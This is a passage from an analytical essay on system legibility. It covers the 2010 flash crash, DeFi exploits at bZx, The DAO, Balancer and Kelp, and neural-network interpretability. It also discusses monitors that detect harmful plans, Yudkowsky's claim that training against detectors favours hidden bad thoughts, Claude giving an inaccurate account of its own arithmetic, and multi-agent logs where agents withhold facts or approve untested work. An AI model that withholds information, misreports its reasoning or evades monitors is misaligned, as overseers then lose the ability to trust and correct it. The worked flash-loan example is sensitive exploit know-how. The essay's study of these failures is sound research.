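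The crash of 6 May 2010 fits Perrow's account well. It involved the selling program, the high-frequency traders, the firms that stopped trading and the stub quotes. None of these was broken, and the worst of the fall took less than five minutes. The halts of August 2015 also support his claim that safety devices can cause accidents by adding new interactions.

His theory also suggests why Citigroup's mistake cost so much less than Knight's. Knight's router sent orders as fast as it could, while the algorithm that received Citigroup's order was designed to sell gradually over the day. The trader therefore had time to notice the mistake and cancel the order after the algorithm had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion.

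The sociologist Andrew Hopkins criticized Perrow's theory in 1999 because it gave no way to measure complexity or coupling. Different people can therefore classify the same system differently, and they may be tempted to call a system complex only after it has failed. Hopkins also argued that very few accidents fit the theory, and in a later paper he claimed that even Three Mile Island does not. A similar fault had occurred at another American plant 18 months before, and managers had failed to pass on the warnings. He thought the accident resulted from ordinary bad management and that better managers could have prevented it.

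Two of the four trading cases support Hopkins. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on test data by mistake. The SEC found that Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The PRA had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls since 2018. Both firms could have avoided their losses without simplifying their systems, by adding a check or limit they already knew how to build.

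Hopkins's criticism is less persuasive for the crash of 2010. The fund manager could have given its program a minimum price, and had once taken more than five hours to sell a similar amount. But no manager was responsible for the market as a whole or knew which other programs were running that afternoon. The Treasury event is harder for both Perrow and Hopkins to explain, because nobody has identified the interaction that Perrow's theory requires or the neglected warning that Hopkins would look for.

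## Financial contracts whose code is public

The regulators who investigated Knight and Citigroup needed legal powers to see the firms' code and records. In *decentralised finance*, or DeFi, most of this material is public. DeFi services, such as lending and trading, run as programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold and update together. Anyone can read the balances and transactions on a public blockchain, and the developers of major services usually also publish their source code. If secrecy were the main reason people misjudge financial systems, DeFi should produce few surprises.

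### Smart contracts and flash loans

A *smart contract* is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold money. It runs when somebody sends it a transaction, and it pays out whatever its code specifies, without human approval. The best-known blockchain for such programs is Ethereum, whose currency is ether (ETH).

A running contract can *call* another contract, which means it starts one of the other's functions and waits for the result. For example, a lending contract might call an exchange to look up a price. A called contract can call others in turn. Developers usually don't need permission to build on someone else's contract.

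If a required condition fails during a transaction, the blockchain undoes every step. This makes *flash loans* possible. A contract can lend a large sum to anyone without collateral, because the blockchain reverses the loan if the borrower hasn't repaid it by the end of the transaction. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, report that by September 2020 the largest lender offered over $1 billion in flash loans. The transaction fee was typically a few dollars.

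### Four contracts and one attack

Qin and colleagues reconstruct an attack of 18 February 2020 that used several contracts at once. The version below uses round numbers. One ETH is worth 100 "coins", and the attacker deals with four contracts.

| Contract | Rule | Why it is sensible alone |
|---|---|---|
| Flash lender | Lend to anyone who repays within the transaction. | The lender can't lose its money. |
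| Exchange | Hold a pool of ETH and coins, and trade at whatever rate keeps ETH × coins constant. | Whichever side runs low gets dearer, so the pool never empties. |
| Shop | Sell coins at 100 per ETH. | This is the market price. |
| Secured lender | Lend ETH against coins worth 1.5 times the loan, at the exchange's current price. | The coins can lose a third of their value before they fail to cover the loan, and nobody has to trust an outsider for the price. |

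The exchange starts with 1,000 ETH and 100,000 coins.

1. The attacker takes a flash loan of 2,000 ETH.
2. She pays 1,000 ETH into the exchange. It now has 2,000 ETH, so it keeps 50,000 coins and gives her the other 50,000. Its price is now 25 coins per ETH, which makes each coin look four times as valuable as it is.
3. She spends the other 1,000 ETH at the shop and gets 100,000 coins.
4. She deposits all 150,000 coins with the secured lender. At 25 per ETH they count as 6,000 ETH, so it lends her 4,000.
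5. She repays the flash loan, keeps 2,000 ETH and never comes back for the coins.

At the true price of 100 coins per ETH, the accounts look like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | nothing | 2,000 ETH | +2,000 ETH |
| Exchange | 1,000 ETH and 100,000 coins | 2,000 ETH and 50,000 coins | +500 ETH |
| Secured lender | 4,000 ETH | 150,000 coins | −2,500 ETH |
| Flash lender and shop | | | 0 |

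The exchange soon loses its gain, because the next trader can bring it 50,000 coins, worth 500 ETH, and take away 1,000 ETH.

In the real attack, a service called bZx provided both the flash loan and the secured loan. The attacker borrowed 7,500 ETH, moved the price from about 268 coins per ETH to 108, and made 2,381 ETH, or roughly $635,000, for a fee of $119. Qin and colleagues wrote a program that took less than 13 milliseconds to find the most profitable amounts, which would have yielded $1.1 million. The hard part was therefore thinking of the right combination of contracts, since the outcome was easy to predict once somebody had chosen them.

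The secured lender's rule is the weak one because it relies on a price that the lender's own customers can move. The rule was safer when moving the price required a fortune. Flash loans, a newer kind of contract, let anyone move it, which made the lender's contract dangerous even though its code had not changed.

Three days earlier, another attacker had made about $350,000 from bZx in a similar-looking attack that had a simpler cause. bZx's code contained a check that would have stopped the trade, but the program didn't run it properly.

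### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. It raised ether worth about $150 million in spring 2016, and in June an attacker diverted about a third of it. In outline, its code for withdrawals did three things:

1. Look up how much the member is owed.
2. Send the money.
3. Set the member's balance to zero.

A member could also be a contract, and a contract's code runs when it receives money. The attacker's contract started another withdrawal each time it received a payment. Step 3 had not happened yet, so the fund looked up the same balance and paid it again. Swapping steps 2 and 3 would have prevented this.

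Qin and colleagues mention The DAO as an example of a faulty contract, which they distinguish from economic attacks that may involve several contracts. The distinction is not clear-cut, because the order of the steps in The DAO's code did no harm until the fund paid a contract that somebody had written to exploit it.

The fund's terms also gave its code priority over any description of it, so some people argued that the attacker had broken no rule. That July, most Ethereum users accepted a change to the ledger that returned the money. A minority refused, and their version of the ledger survives as Ethereum Classic.

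### Balancer's rounding error

Balancer is an exchange made of pools, like the one in the example but with more complex formulas. On 3 November 2025, attackers emptied many of its pools on several blockchains. According to ForkLog, Balancer preliminarily attributed the attack to calculations that wrongly rounded down, combined with a feature that lets traders make a series of swaps and settle at the end.

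Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), whose firm OpenZeppelin had audited earlier versions of the code, explain how the pool rounded amounts. Contracts record money in whole units, each often a billionth of a billionth of a token. Before a swap, the pool multiplied amounts by an exchange rate, in one case about 1.0581324, and rounded the result down to a whole unit.

| Units | Exact result | Result after rounding | Share lost |
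|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000,000 | 17,988,250.9 | 17,988,250 | 0.000005% |
| 50 | 52.9 | 52 | 1.7% |
| 17 | 17.99 | 17 | 5.5% |

The loss matters only if the pool is almost empty, so the attackers first drained it. Because settlement came at the end, they could in effect borrow shares in a pool and exchange them for nearly all the money in it. They then repeated a cycle of three swaps. One set up the balances, one moved 17 units at the wrong price, and one prepared the next round. Check Point Research's *How an Attacker Drained 128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* counts more than 65 tiny swaps. BlockSec's independent *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) attributes the profit to the errors lowering the calculated price of the pool's shares, which let the attackers pay back what they had borrowed and keep the difference.

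Balancer later put the theft at $121.1 million, of which emergency action protected or recovered $45.7 million, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. Other estimates run from just over $100 million to $128 million. The transactions are public, but analysts must choose which copies of Balancer's code to include and how to price each token.

### Four years of audits

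Auditors had seen this rounding before. The dates come from Brener and colleagues and from *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) by Trail of Bits, another of the auditors.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February–March 2021 | OpenZeppelin audits the first pools. A comment in the code warns that rounding causes no error unless somebody replaces the function that supplies the multiplier. |
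| July 2021 | Balancer's developers replace that function in a new type of pool. |
| August–September 2021 | OpenZeppelin audits changes to an older type. During and just after this audit, the developers add two more types with the replaced function, both outside its scope. |
| October 2021 | Trail of Bits reports the rounding problem in one of these types but can't determine whether anyone could exploit it. |
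| September 2022 | Trail of Bits audits the type that attackers later emptied. The mathematical library it relies on is outside the scope. |

The later version of the comment also omits the warning and mentions only that the effect of rounding should be minimal, so a new reader had no reason to ask about the replaced function. MYCIN's tetracycline rule similarly left out the fact an editor would need to recognize when the rule stopped being safe.

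The faulty line was readable, and Trail of Bits found it four years before the attack. The firm couldn't work out whether an error of one unit could ever matter, because that depended on the type of pool, how empty it was and what else a trader could do before settling. Four firms reviewed parts of the code, each with a different scope. Brener and colleagues recommend that projects keep at least one auditor continuously. They sell such services, but the timeline supports their recommendation. Certora (2025) adds that Balancer's versions also went through formal verification, so the proofs evidently didn't cover this error.

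### A forged message at Kelp

A case from April 2026 was more than twice as large and involved separate projects. Kelp issues a token called rsETH, backed by ether that Kelp has deposited to earn a return. People also use copies of rsETH on other blockchains. A *bridge* locks tokens on Ethereum and issues the same number of copies elsewhere, so the locked tokens should always cover the copies.

On 18 April an attacker forged a message that 116,500 copies had come back. Kelp's bridge required approval from only one outside verifier, which approved the message. The bridge released tokens worth about $292 million and had 223 tokens left. According to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)*, the attacker deposited most of the released tokens at Aave, a lending service, and borrowed ether worth about $193 million against them.

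Aave reports that its contracts worked as designed throughout. Aave has an interest in this conclusion, but its account of the events supports the claim. The contracts' rules accepted rsETH at its usual price and included no way to detect that the bridge had just lost nearly everything it held. Two days later, Aave's ether pools on five blockchains had nothing left to pay out, which affected depositors who may never have heard of Kelp.

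Aave could read every relevant balance but still couldn't calculate its loss, because no contract specified how Kelp had to allocate the shortfall. Aave estimated a loss of $123.7 million if Kelp spread the shortfall over all rsETH, and $230.1 million if only the copies on other blockchains lost value. Borrowers could owe at most 95% of the value of their deposits, so each loan could absorb a fall of at least 5% before Aave lost money. Spreading the shortfall over all rsETH would use this margin on more loans. The proofs about debt networks showed that a regulator with a full list of credit default swaps can also be unable to calculate the losses.

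Kelp also disagreed with LayerZero, whose technology the bridge used, about who was to blame for relying on one verifier. The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026) reports Kelp's reply that this was LayerZero's default setting. Readers can use public records to check what the setting was, but those records don't show who should have questioned it.

### How contracts connect

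*Disentangling Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Compositions* (Kitzler, Victor and colleagues, 2021) maps the connections between protocols on Ethereum. A *protocol* here is a set of contracts that together provide one service. Most interactions between protocols took place inside a single strongly connected component, a part of the network where a chain of links leads from any member to any other. Exchanges and lenders were especially central.

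Kitzler and colleagues also tried standard community detection methods, which look for groups with many links inside and few links between them. These methods couldn't separate the protocols. That is close to a test of Simon's near-decomposability, and the protocols fail it. Somebody who reads one protocol as a module can't assume that it has few links to the rest. The map doesn't show how much harm would pass along each link, though, and many calls may carry very little risk.

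In *Formal Analysis of Composable DeFi Protocols*, Tolmach, Li and colleagues (2021) describe each protocol in a mathematical notation for interacting programs, then check properties of the combination. Their case study combines the exchange Curve with the lender Compound. This method could catch faults that no one would see by reading either protocol alone, but it covers only the contracts in the model, and an attacker can write a new contract at any time.

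Researchers are still working out what it means for a combination to be safe. One earlier test compares the most that an attacker can extract from a system S, written MEV(S), with the most she can extract after a new contract Δ joins it. The contract passes if

MEV(S | Δ) ≤ (1 + ε) × MEV(S),

where ε is the increase people are willing to tolerate. *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions* (2026) points out that this test can be wrong in both directions. Suppose an attacker has enough capital for one attack, and can take either £100 from the old contracts or £80 from the new one. The most she can get is still £100, so the new contract passes although she could empty it. Now suppose nobody can extract anything from the old contracts. A new contract that leaks £1 then fails for every ε, even if it has no connection with them.

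### Sorting losses by cause

*SoK* (2022), a survey of 181 DeFi incidents, found that the most common type was manipulation of price sources, at 15%. "Permissionless interactions", where a contract deals with others that nobody has vetted, were second at 10.5%. If no incident is counted twice, about a quarter involved something outside the contract that lost the money. This is only a rough estimate of how many involved interactions between contracts, because some price sources are outside data feeds.

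A flash loan is not a reliable sign of it either. *Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022) lists flash-loan attacks that cost between $24 million and $200 million each, but it also describes cases, such as Grim Finance, where the loan only supplied money to exploit the same kind of fault as The DAO's.

Stolen or misused keys, the secret credentials that authorise transactions, cause much larger losses than attacks on code. CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports figures from the security firm Blockaid. Attacks on code made up nearly four in five of 212 incidents, but misused keys accounted for about $790 million of the $1.1 billion lost. The 170 or so attacks on code therefore cost less than $2 million each on average. A thief with the right key can rob a system that everybody understands, so most of the money lost is weak evidence about readable rules.

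Blockaid almost certainly counted Kelp's $292 million loss as key misuse, because all other causes together totaled only about $310 million, and $80 million of that came from a different type of attack on Resolv. The remaining $230 million is too small to include Kelp's loss. That loss spread to Aave only because one protocol accepted another's token. Surveys tend to give each incident a single label, and a label for how the attacker got in omits how the damage spread.

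I don't think these surveys can show what share of losses was due to interaction. It would be more useful to ask whether someone who read only one contract could have seen the danger than whether changing that contract would have prevented the loss, since a change nearly always would have. Someone who read only The DAO's contract probably could have seen the danger. For bZx's secured loans, the reader also had to know about flash loans. For Balancer, a reader did notice the fault but not the danger.

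### Fast explanations and long records

Public records make failures quicker to explain. Certora identified Balancer's rounding error 90 minutes after telling the company that it was investigating. BlockSec published its analysis two days after the attack, and Balancer's preliminary report agreed with it. Government staff took nearly five months to explain the crash of 6 May 2010, and researchers kept proposing other causes. But Balancer's failure was also easier to explain because one project had written all the faulty code.

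The ledger also showed who had lost what. Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, proposed returning about $8 million of rescued money to the people who held shares in each pool at a set moment. That moment was just before the first attack on each blockchain for money that outsiders had rescued, and later for pools that Balancer had rescued itself. Many people held their shares through other services, whose contracts appeared on the ledger as the owners. A contributor traced these shares through several layers of contracts to the people behind them.

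Some contracts have also held large sums for years with no known loss. One, which has run since 2017, exchanges ether one-for-one with a standard token called WETH. It has only a few dozen lines, nobody can change them, and it depends on almost nothing else, although a huge number of contracts use it. Being used by many other contracts doesn't seem to put a contract at risk in itself, but relying on another contract can, as the February 2020 attack shows. The exchanges whose prices the attacker moved worked normally, and the lender that relied on them lost the money.

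A contract may also have a clean record because nobody has looked hard enough. In January 2026, an attacker took $26 million from Truebit, whose code had been vulnerable since its launch almost five years earlier. The contract had once held several times as much. Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026) mentions speculation that attackers now use AI to re-examine forgotten code, which would make old contracts more transparent to thieves even though the code has not changed.

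### Attackers as paid readers

DeFi code is public and its auditors are skilled, so it comes close to a fair test of open rules with competent readers. But it also offers a much larger reward for finding the worst possible input than most rule-based systems do. No ordinary customer would swap 17 units of a token, worth far less than a penny, dozens of times in a row, so a bank could have the same rounding error in its software for decades without losing anything noticeable. DeFi losses are therefore a poor guide to how often readable rules go wrong by accident, but better evidence that code can contain dangerous combinations even after experts have read and approved it.

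The rewards also favor attackers. Balancer had promised to pay outsiders who rescued money during an attack 10% of what they saved, up to $1 million per rescue, while the attackers stood to gain over $100 million. Defenders sometimes have time to act, since *SoK* found that 56% of attacks took more than one transaction.

DeFi is a natural experiment without a comparison group, because nobody has run the same contracts with the same money but with the code kept secret. Publishing the code helps thieves find faults, but it also helps auditors and volunteers find them first. Surveys of losses leave out faults that someone fixed before a thief could use them.

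## Whether learned models are harder to read than hand-written rules of equal scope

Neural networks are the standard example of a black box, even though their contents can be fully public. A network turns its input into numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, and repeats this over many layers. Programmers write that procedure, but training sets the weights, starting from random values and adjusting them slightly, over and over, to bring the output closer to the target. Anyone with the file can look up every weight and record every multiplication in a run. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, so reading them at one per second would take about 5,500 years.

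People can trace the individual steps of a network's computation, but they can't take in the whole at once. Networks are also hard to understand. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says that when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses certain words. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares building such models to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can do without knowing how the plant works.

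A comment on *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* sorts engineered things by whether "why did it do that?" has a straightforward answer. It says the question does for planes, bridges, the Linux kernel and rule-based AI, but not for plant varieties, most drugs and trained networks. But rule-based AI has had a much narrower scope than language models. Several writers on AI forums have argued that a hand-written system of equal scope would be just as hard to read because the difficulty comes from the subject matter.

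### Labels on a causal diagram

Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, starts from a textbook diagram of causes. The season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The words that make the diagram look easy to read play no part in the mathematics. If we replace them with random strings, the model behaves exactly as before, but a reader can no longer tell what it is about.

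Wentworth treats interpretability as the task of connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world. A label reading "tree" doesn't show that the part it names responds to trees, so someone would have to check, just as they would for an unlabelled neuron.

The loan rules would also be hard to read if they were written as "if q7 is below 20,000, output 0". But q7 is the number an applicant types in a box marked "yearly income", so a reader can recover its meaning in a minute. This is much harder for a quantity that emerged from training and is computed halfway through a long calculation. One commenter similarly argued that the trouble comes from learning rather than from networks, since an engineer could choose a meaning for every neuron in advance and set the weights to match.

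Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed with the main point but thought the title overstated it. If a causal model needs 5 unlabelled numbers for a task and a neural network needs 5,000, he argued, the causal model is easier to read. But if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is readable and the difference hardly matters. He would have preferred a title saying that systems built on logic or probability *can* be giant inscrutable messes too.

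Another objection is that designers know the overall structure of the systems they build. If researchers discovered that a network was applying a known inference method to a huge diagram of causes, that would be great progress, even if they still couldn't read the diagram. A designer who builds the system that way already knows this.

### Where a fact about tyres would be stored

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn (2023) applies the argument to language. People can write about anything that exists, might exist or couldn't exist, so a program that predicts text well has to represent a great deal of the world. 1a3orn predicts that any learned model that matched GPT-4 at predicting text would at first be very hard to interpret, whatever it was made of.

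In a comment on *Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025), Byrnes framed the same idea as a dilemma by asking whether "tires are usually black" is written in the source code.

- If it is, so are countless facts like it, along with their exceptions (muddy tyres, for instance). The code becomes enormous and unreadable because the world is complicated.
- If it isn't, the code must describe a way of learning such facts. That code may be short and clear, but so was the code that trained GPT-3.

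Making the network smaller doesn't solve the problem. An average adult knows about 20,000 words, so a model with only 175,000 weights would have fewer than nine weights for each word and everything connected with it.

How hard an enormous body of code would be to understand depends on how much its facts affect each other. A long price list is easy to use, and Cyc could justify its answers step by step despite its size. Size alone therefore doesn't establish the first half of the dilemma, that such code would be unreadable.

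### Legg's theorem

Wyeth argues that a short, elegant learning program wouldn't stay elegant. He expects it to learn and modify itself until it looks like noise, and calls this intuitive speculation with some mathematical support. Part of that support is a theorem Shane Legg published in 2006. Roughly stated, a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. A sequence's complexity here is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

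The proof is short. Take any prediction program *p* that forecasts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s.

1. Write a second program that runs *p* on the digits so far and then outputs the opposite of its forecast.
2. The resulting sequence makes *p* wrong every time.
3. The second program consists of *p* plus a few fixed lines, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than *p*.
4. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence barely more complex than itself. One that succeeds on all sequences up to complexity *n* must have a complexity of at least about *n*.

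The theorem covers all sequences up to a given complexity, including those built to defeat the predictor, and a useful system can ignore most of them. It suggests that nobody can compress broad knowledge into one page of code, which rules out the simplest hope for a readable AI. But because the theorem only concerns length, it leaves open whether people could read the longer program, as they can a long price list.

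### Yudkowsky's position

These essays partly respond to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and popularised the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices". In *AGI Ruin* (MIRI, 2022), he says we have no idea what is going on inside these matrices, and that graphs of a model's attention don't help us tell whether it is planning to kill us. He adds that detecting such a plan in one system wouldn't tell anyone how to build a system without it. Training a model against a detector of bad thoughts, he argues, would also favour bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

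He attributes only part of the difficulty to the matrices. Even if people could see past the numbers, he expects the contents would be too alien to translate well into human thinking. His view is therefore closer to 1a3orn's than the slogan suggests. But in the same essay, he says that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated thinking machines work, which may be why some readers thought he believed in a readable alternative.

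Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw the contrast with hand-built systems more sharply in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say the engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could have fully explained the meaning of every number in it, because they wouldn't have added a part whose purpose they didn't know. Yudkowsky and Soares put progress on interpreting neural networks at less than a thousandth of that level, though they say they didn't calculate the figure.

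Deep Blue only played chess, so comparing it with learned models that do more is not a comparison of equal scope. No one could check everything behind one of its moves, either. It examined over 100 million positions a second, so a move that took three minutes could depend on some 20 billion of them. People also leave parts they don't understand in hand-built systems, as Knight Capital did with Power Peg.

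### Three replies

One reply to Byrnes draws on secure software engineering. Engineers who want to prove a program safe restrict how they write it from the start, because proving an arbitrary program safe may be hopeless. AI developers could similarly use only methods that never produce calculations nobody can analyse.

Engineers can already prove some properties of a learned model without being able to read it. A standard language model performs a fixed number of steps for each word it adds to a given text, so they can prove that every step finishes, whatever the weights are. But a property has to be stated precisely before it can be proved, and nobody knows how to write "never deceives the user" as precisely as "finishes within a million steps". MIRI's early researchers had a more ambitious goal. They hoped to prove that a system would keep its original goals as it rewrote itself, even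 if its final form was unreadable, but they didn't find a proof.

A second reply is that the facts must be learned but could still be stored in a readable format. The learning program might store each concept as a record of a known type, used in known ways. Anyone could look up a record, even if there were a billion of them and nobody could read them all. A commenter on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* imagines a ChatGPT written in tidy Python, with a chess engine, an algebra package and a long list of facts. Changing "penguins live in Antarctica" to "penguins live in Canada" would make penguins appear in its poems about Canada. The weak point is probably the code that decides which facts matter to a poem, since it would have to handle most of the task and the commenter doesn't describe it.

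The third reply is to keep only the AI's values readable, not its world knowledge. A very capable AI will know things we don't, the argument goes, but its aims could be short and clear. But those values have to refer to the knowledge. Suppose our lender replaces its rules with "refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 10%", and a neural network estimates the risk. The rule is clear, but nobody can say why an applicant was refused without reading the network. A rule about "harming people" would likewise depend on what the system had learned to count as harm and as people. Current language models don't separate values from knowledge, because the same weights hold both the knowledge and whatever guides decisions.

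### Tasks that rules and networks can both do

Nobody has written a program by hand that handles language as well as a large model, so a comparison at that scope is impossible, but some smaller tasks allow one.

| Task | Hand-written version | What researchers found in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113 | one line | rotations around a circle |
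| Add 36 and 59 | one line | one path for the rough size, another for the last digit |
| Decide whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger | one line | interference from dates and Bible verses |

Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a tiny network had learned to add numbers by treating each one as an angle, as if on a clock with 113 hours, and adding the angles. This method is correct and even elegant, but finding it took expert investigation. In a study Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added two numbers to get 95. The model described carrying the one, as pupils learn to do at school, but the researchers saw a different method inside the model.

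In the third case, the research lab Transluce examined a small model that gave 9.11 as the larger number. The lab found strong activity in parts of the model associated with the 9/11 attacks, dates and Bible verses, where 11 does come after 9. When it suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that the same correction would have been trivial in a five-line program.

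The learned versions were harder to read because training finds whatever works in a network, not what is easiest for people to follow. The subject matter can't explain the difficulty, since a child can learn all three tasks. One known complication is *superposition*, in which networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so a single neuron can take part in several unrelated concepts. A commenter raised superposition as an objection to 1a3orn's essay, and 1a3orn agreed that the essay had made interpretation sound too easy.

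For years, chess programs evaluated positions with hand-written terms for things like pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, added a small neural network in 2020 and dropped its hand-written evaluation in early 2024. The network is harder to read but plays better, so it may also contain more knowledge of chess.

An OpenAI experiment comes closest to separating the effect of a model's subject matter from the effect of its structure. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues described sparse language models, trained on Python code with nearly all weights forced to zero so that each neuron has few connections. They compared these with ordinary models that predicted code equally well. For a set of simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, the part of the network responsible for the task was about 16 times smaller in the sparse models.

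The models covered the same subject and performed equally well, differing only in structure, so structure accounts for a good part of the difficulty of reading them. But the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing for the same ability, and the team didn't know how to scale them beyond tens of millions of working weights. The sparse models may also get harder to read as the subject widens, as 1a3orn would predict.

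### How much of a large network people can explain

Researchers who reverse-engineer networks look for *features* (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts) and *circuits* (the connections through which features affect each other). *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* traces both terms to a 2020 paper by OpenAI's interpretability team, which presented them as speculative claims.

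No one seems to have published a credible figure for the share of a large network that people understand. In a 2023 essay, 1a3orn listed real successes, such as editing a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but conceded that most weights in models like GPT-4 remained unexplained. 1a3orn also overstated one success at first, claiming that researchers could make a maze-solving program pursue any goal. One of the researchers then commented that they could redirect it to about half the locations in many mazes.

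In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers built a simplified copy of a language model from features that people could try to interpret, then traced how these features led to particular answers. They reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Working through even a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours. Their largest copy of this type chose the same next word as the original model only about half the time, so researchers have to add correction terms that nobody has interpreted.

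An earlier OpenAI study showed the same gap in another way. In 2024, Gao and colleagues extracted 16 million features from GPT-4. When they made the model work from those features alone, its predictions were about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features evidently missed much of what made GPT-4 better than its predecessors.

Some researchers now aim for less than a full explanation. Rob Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview with Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be a real help when combined with other methods. This is a hope rather than a measurement. Partial detection is also more useful for raising an alarm than for explaining a decision. If a harmful plan involves three concepts and a monitor has an independent 90% chance of catching each, the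 monitor will catch at least one 99.9% of the time but all three only 73% of the time.

### Whether explained parts add up

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* that researchers can describe every part of a network correctly and still not explain the whole, if they have divided it in the wrong places. Layers may be the wrong divisions, even though they look like natural ones, because a calculation may be spread across several layers or share one layer with others.

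They propose a test for explanations. Someone who has only the description of a part should be able to rebuild what the part does, to within an error ε. "A mathematical function" is a true description of any part and fails this test. Among explanations that pass, they prefer the shortest. They justify this by counting the information needed to convey a model's behaviour:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs.

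A vague explanation is short but needs many corrections, while a copy of all the weights needs none and explains nothing.

If every description is exact, the rebuilt parts must reproduce the whole. If small errors are allowed, they can grow as they pass from part to part, so the rebuilt parts may not reproduce the whole. For example, if a network has 80 layers, each explanation is right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent and never cancel, the whole chain is right about 45% of the time. Gauderis and colleagues propose a mathematical framework but don't use it to measure how well anyone has explained a large model. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that current explanations are still far from reproducing a whole model when combined.

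### Agents that exchange plain English

Developers now also build systems from several language models. Each model, or *agent*, has a role, such as planner, programmer or tester, and the agents coordinate mostly by sending each other messages in ordinary English. Anyone can read the instructions and messages, which makes the system a glass box at that level, but each model in it is still a black box.

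Mert Cemri and colleagues examined how such systems fail in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, first published in March 2025. Six experts studied 150 logs that averaged over 15,000 lines each. At one second a line, reading them all would take 26 days without a break. The team sorted the failures into 14 types, which fall into three groups. Their first version gave these shares:

| Group | Example | Share of failures |
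|---|---|---|
| Poor specification | An agent ignores its role or repeats finished steps | 42% |
| Agents working at cross purposes | An agent withholds something another needs | 37% |
| Poor checking | An agent approves work without testing it properly | 21% |

In one log, a supervising agent told another to log in to a phone service with an email address. The second agent read the service's instructions, which required a phone number, but tried the email address without telling the supervisor, so the login failed. In another system, agents that were asked to write a chess program checked that the code ran but not that it followed the rules of chess.

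A later version of the paper covers seven systems and over 1,600 logs, and reports failure rates between 41% and 87%. These rates depend on which tasks the researchers chose, and newer models may do better. Clearer roles and an extra checking step improved one system's results by about 14%, though many failures remained. Part of the problem seems to be how developers organise the agents, as Newman argued about climate code.

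People could understand these failures by reading the logs. After several rounds of refining the definitions, the experts agreed closely on which types occurred (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the log of the failed login shows only that the agent read the instructions and then ignored them, not why. Finding out why would require examining the network, because the agent's own explanation could be wrong, as Claude's was when it described how it did addition.

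### Finding the agent and the step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could find the cause of a failure from the full log. They collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, human annotators marked the agent responsible and the *decisive error*, the earliest step where correcting the agent's action would have turned failure into success.

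The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Models that were given the whole log at once were better at identifying the agent, while those that went through it one step at a time were better at identifying the step. The human annotators were also unsure about some cases and had to discuss their disagreements.

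Part of the difficulty comes from the definition, which requires knowing what would have happened if one message had been different. Nobody can determine this from a log alone. Agents also vary from run to run, so even a rerun with the corrected message might fail for another reason. In the AWS outage, by contrast, engineers could work out from fixed rules which changes would have prevented the failure.

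Later work has improved the scores by addressing this question directly. In September 2025, Alva West and colleagues published a method that has a model suggest a hidden cause and a correction, then predict the result of that correction. It found the right step in 47% of the logs from automatically designed systems, compared with 17% for their baseline, and in 29% of the logs from more complex hand-designed systems, compared with 12%. That same month, Guibin Zhang and colleagues described AgenTracer, a small model trained on failures with known causes. They knew the causes because they had either replaced individual steps and rerun the task or planted the errors themselves. AgenTracer beat much larger general models by up to 18%.

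Both results come from logs of systems that developers already knew were failing. Investigators of a live system also have to notice that something is wrong, and when an agent withholds a fact, the messages show no sign of it.
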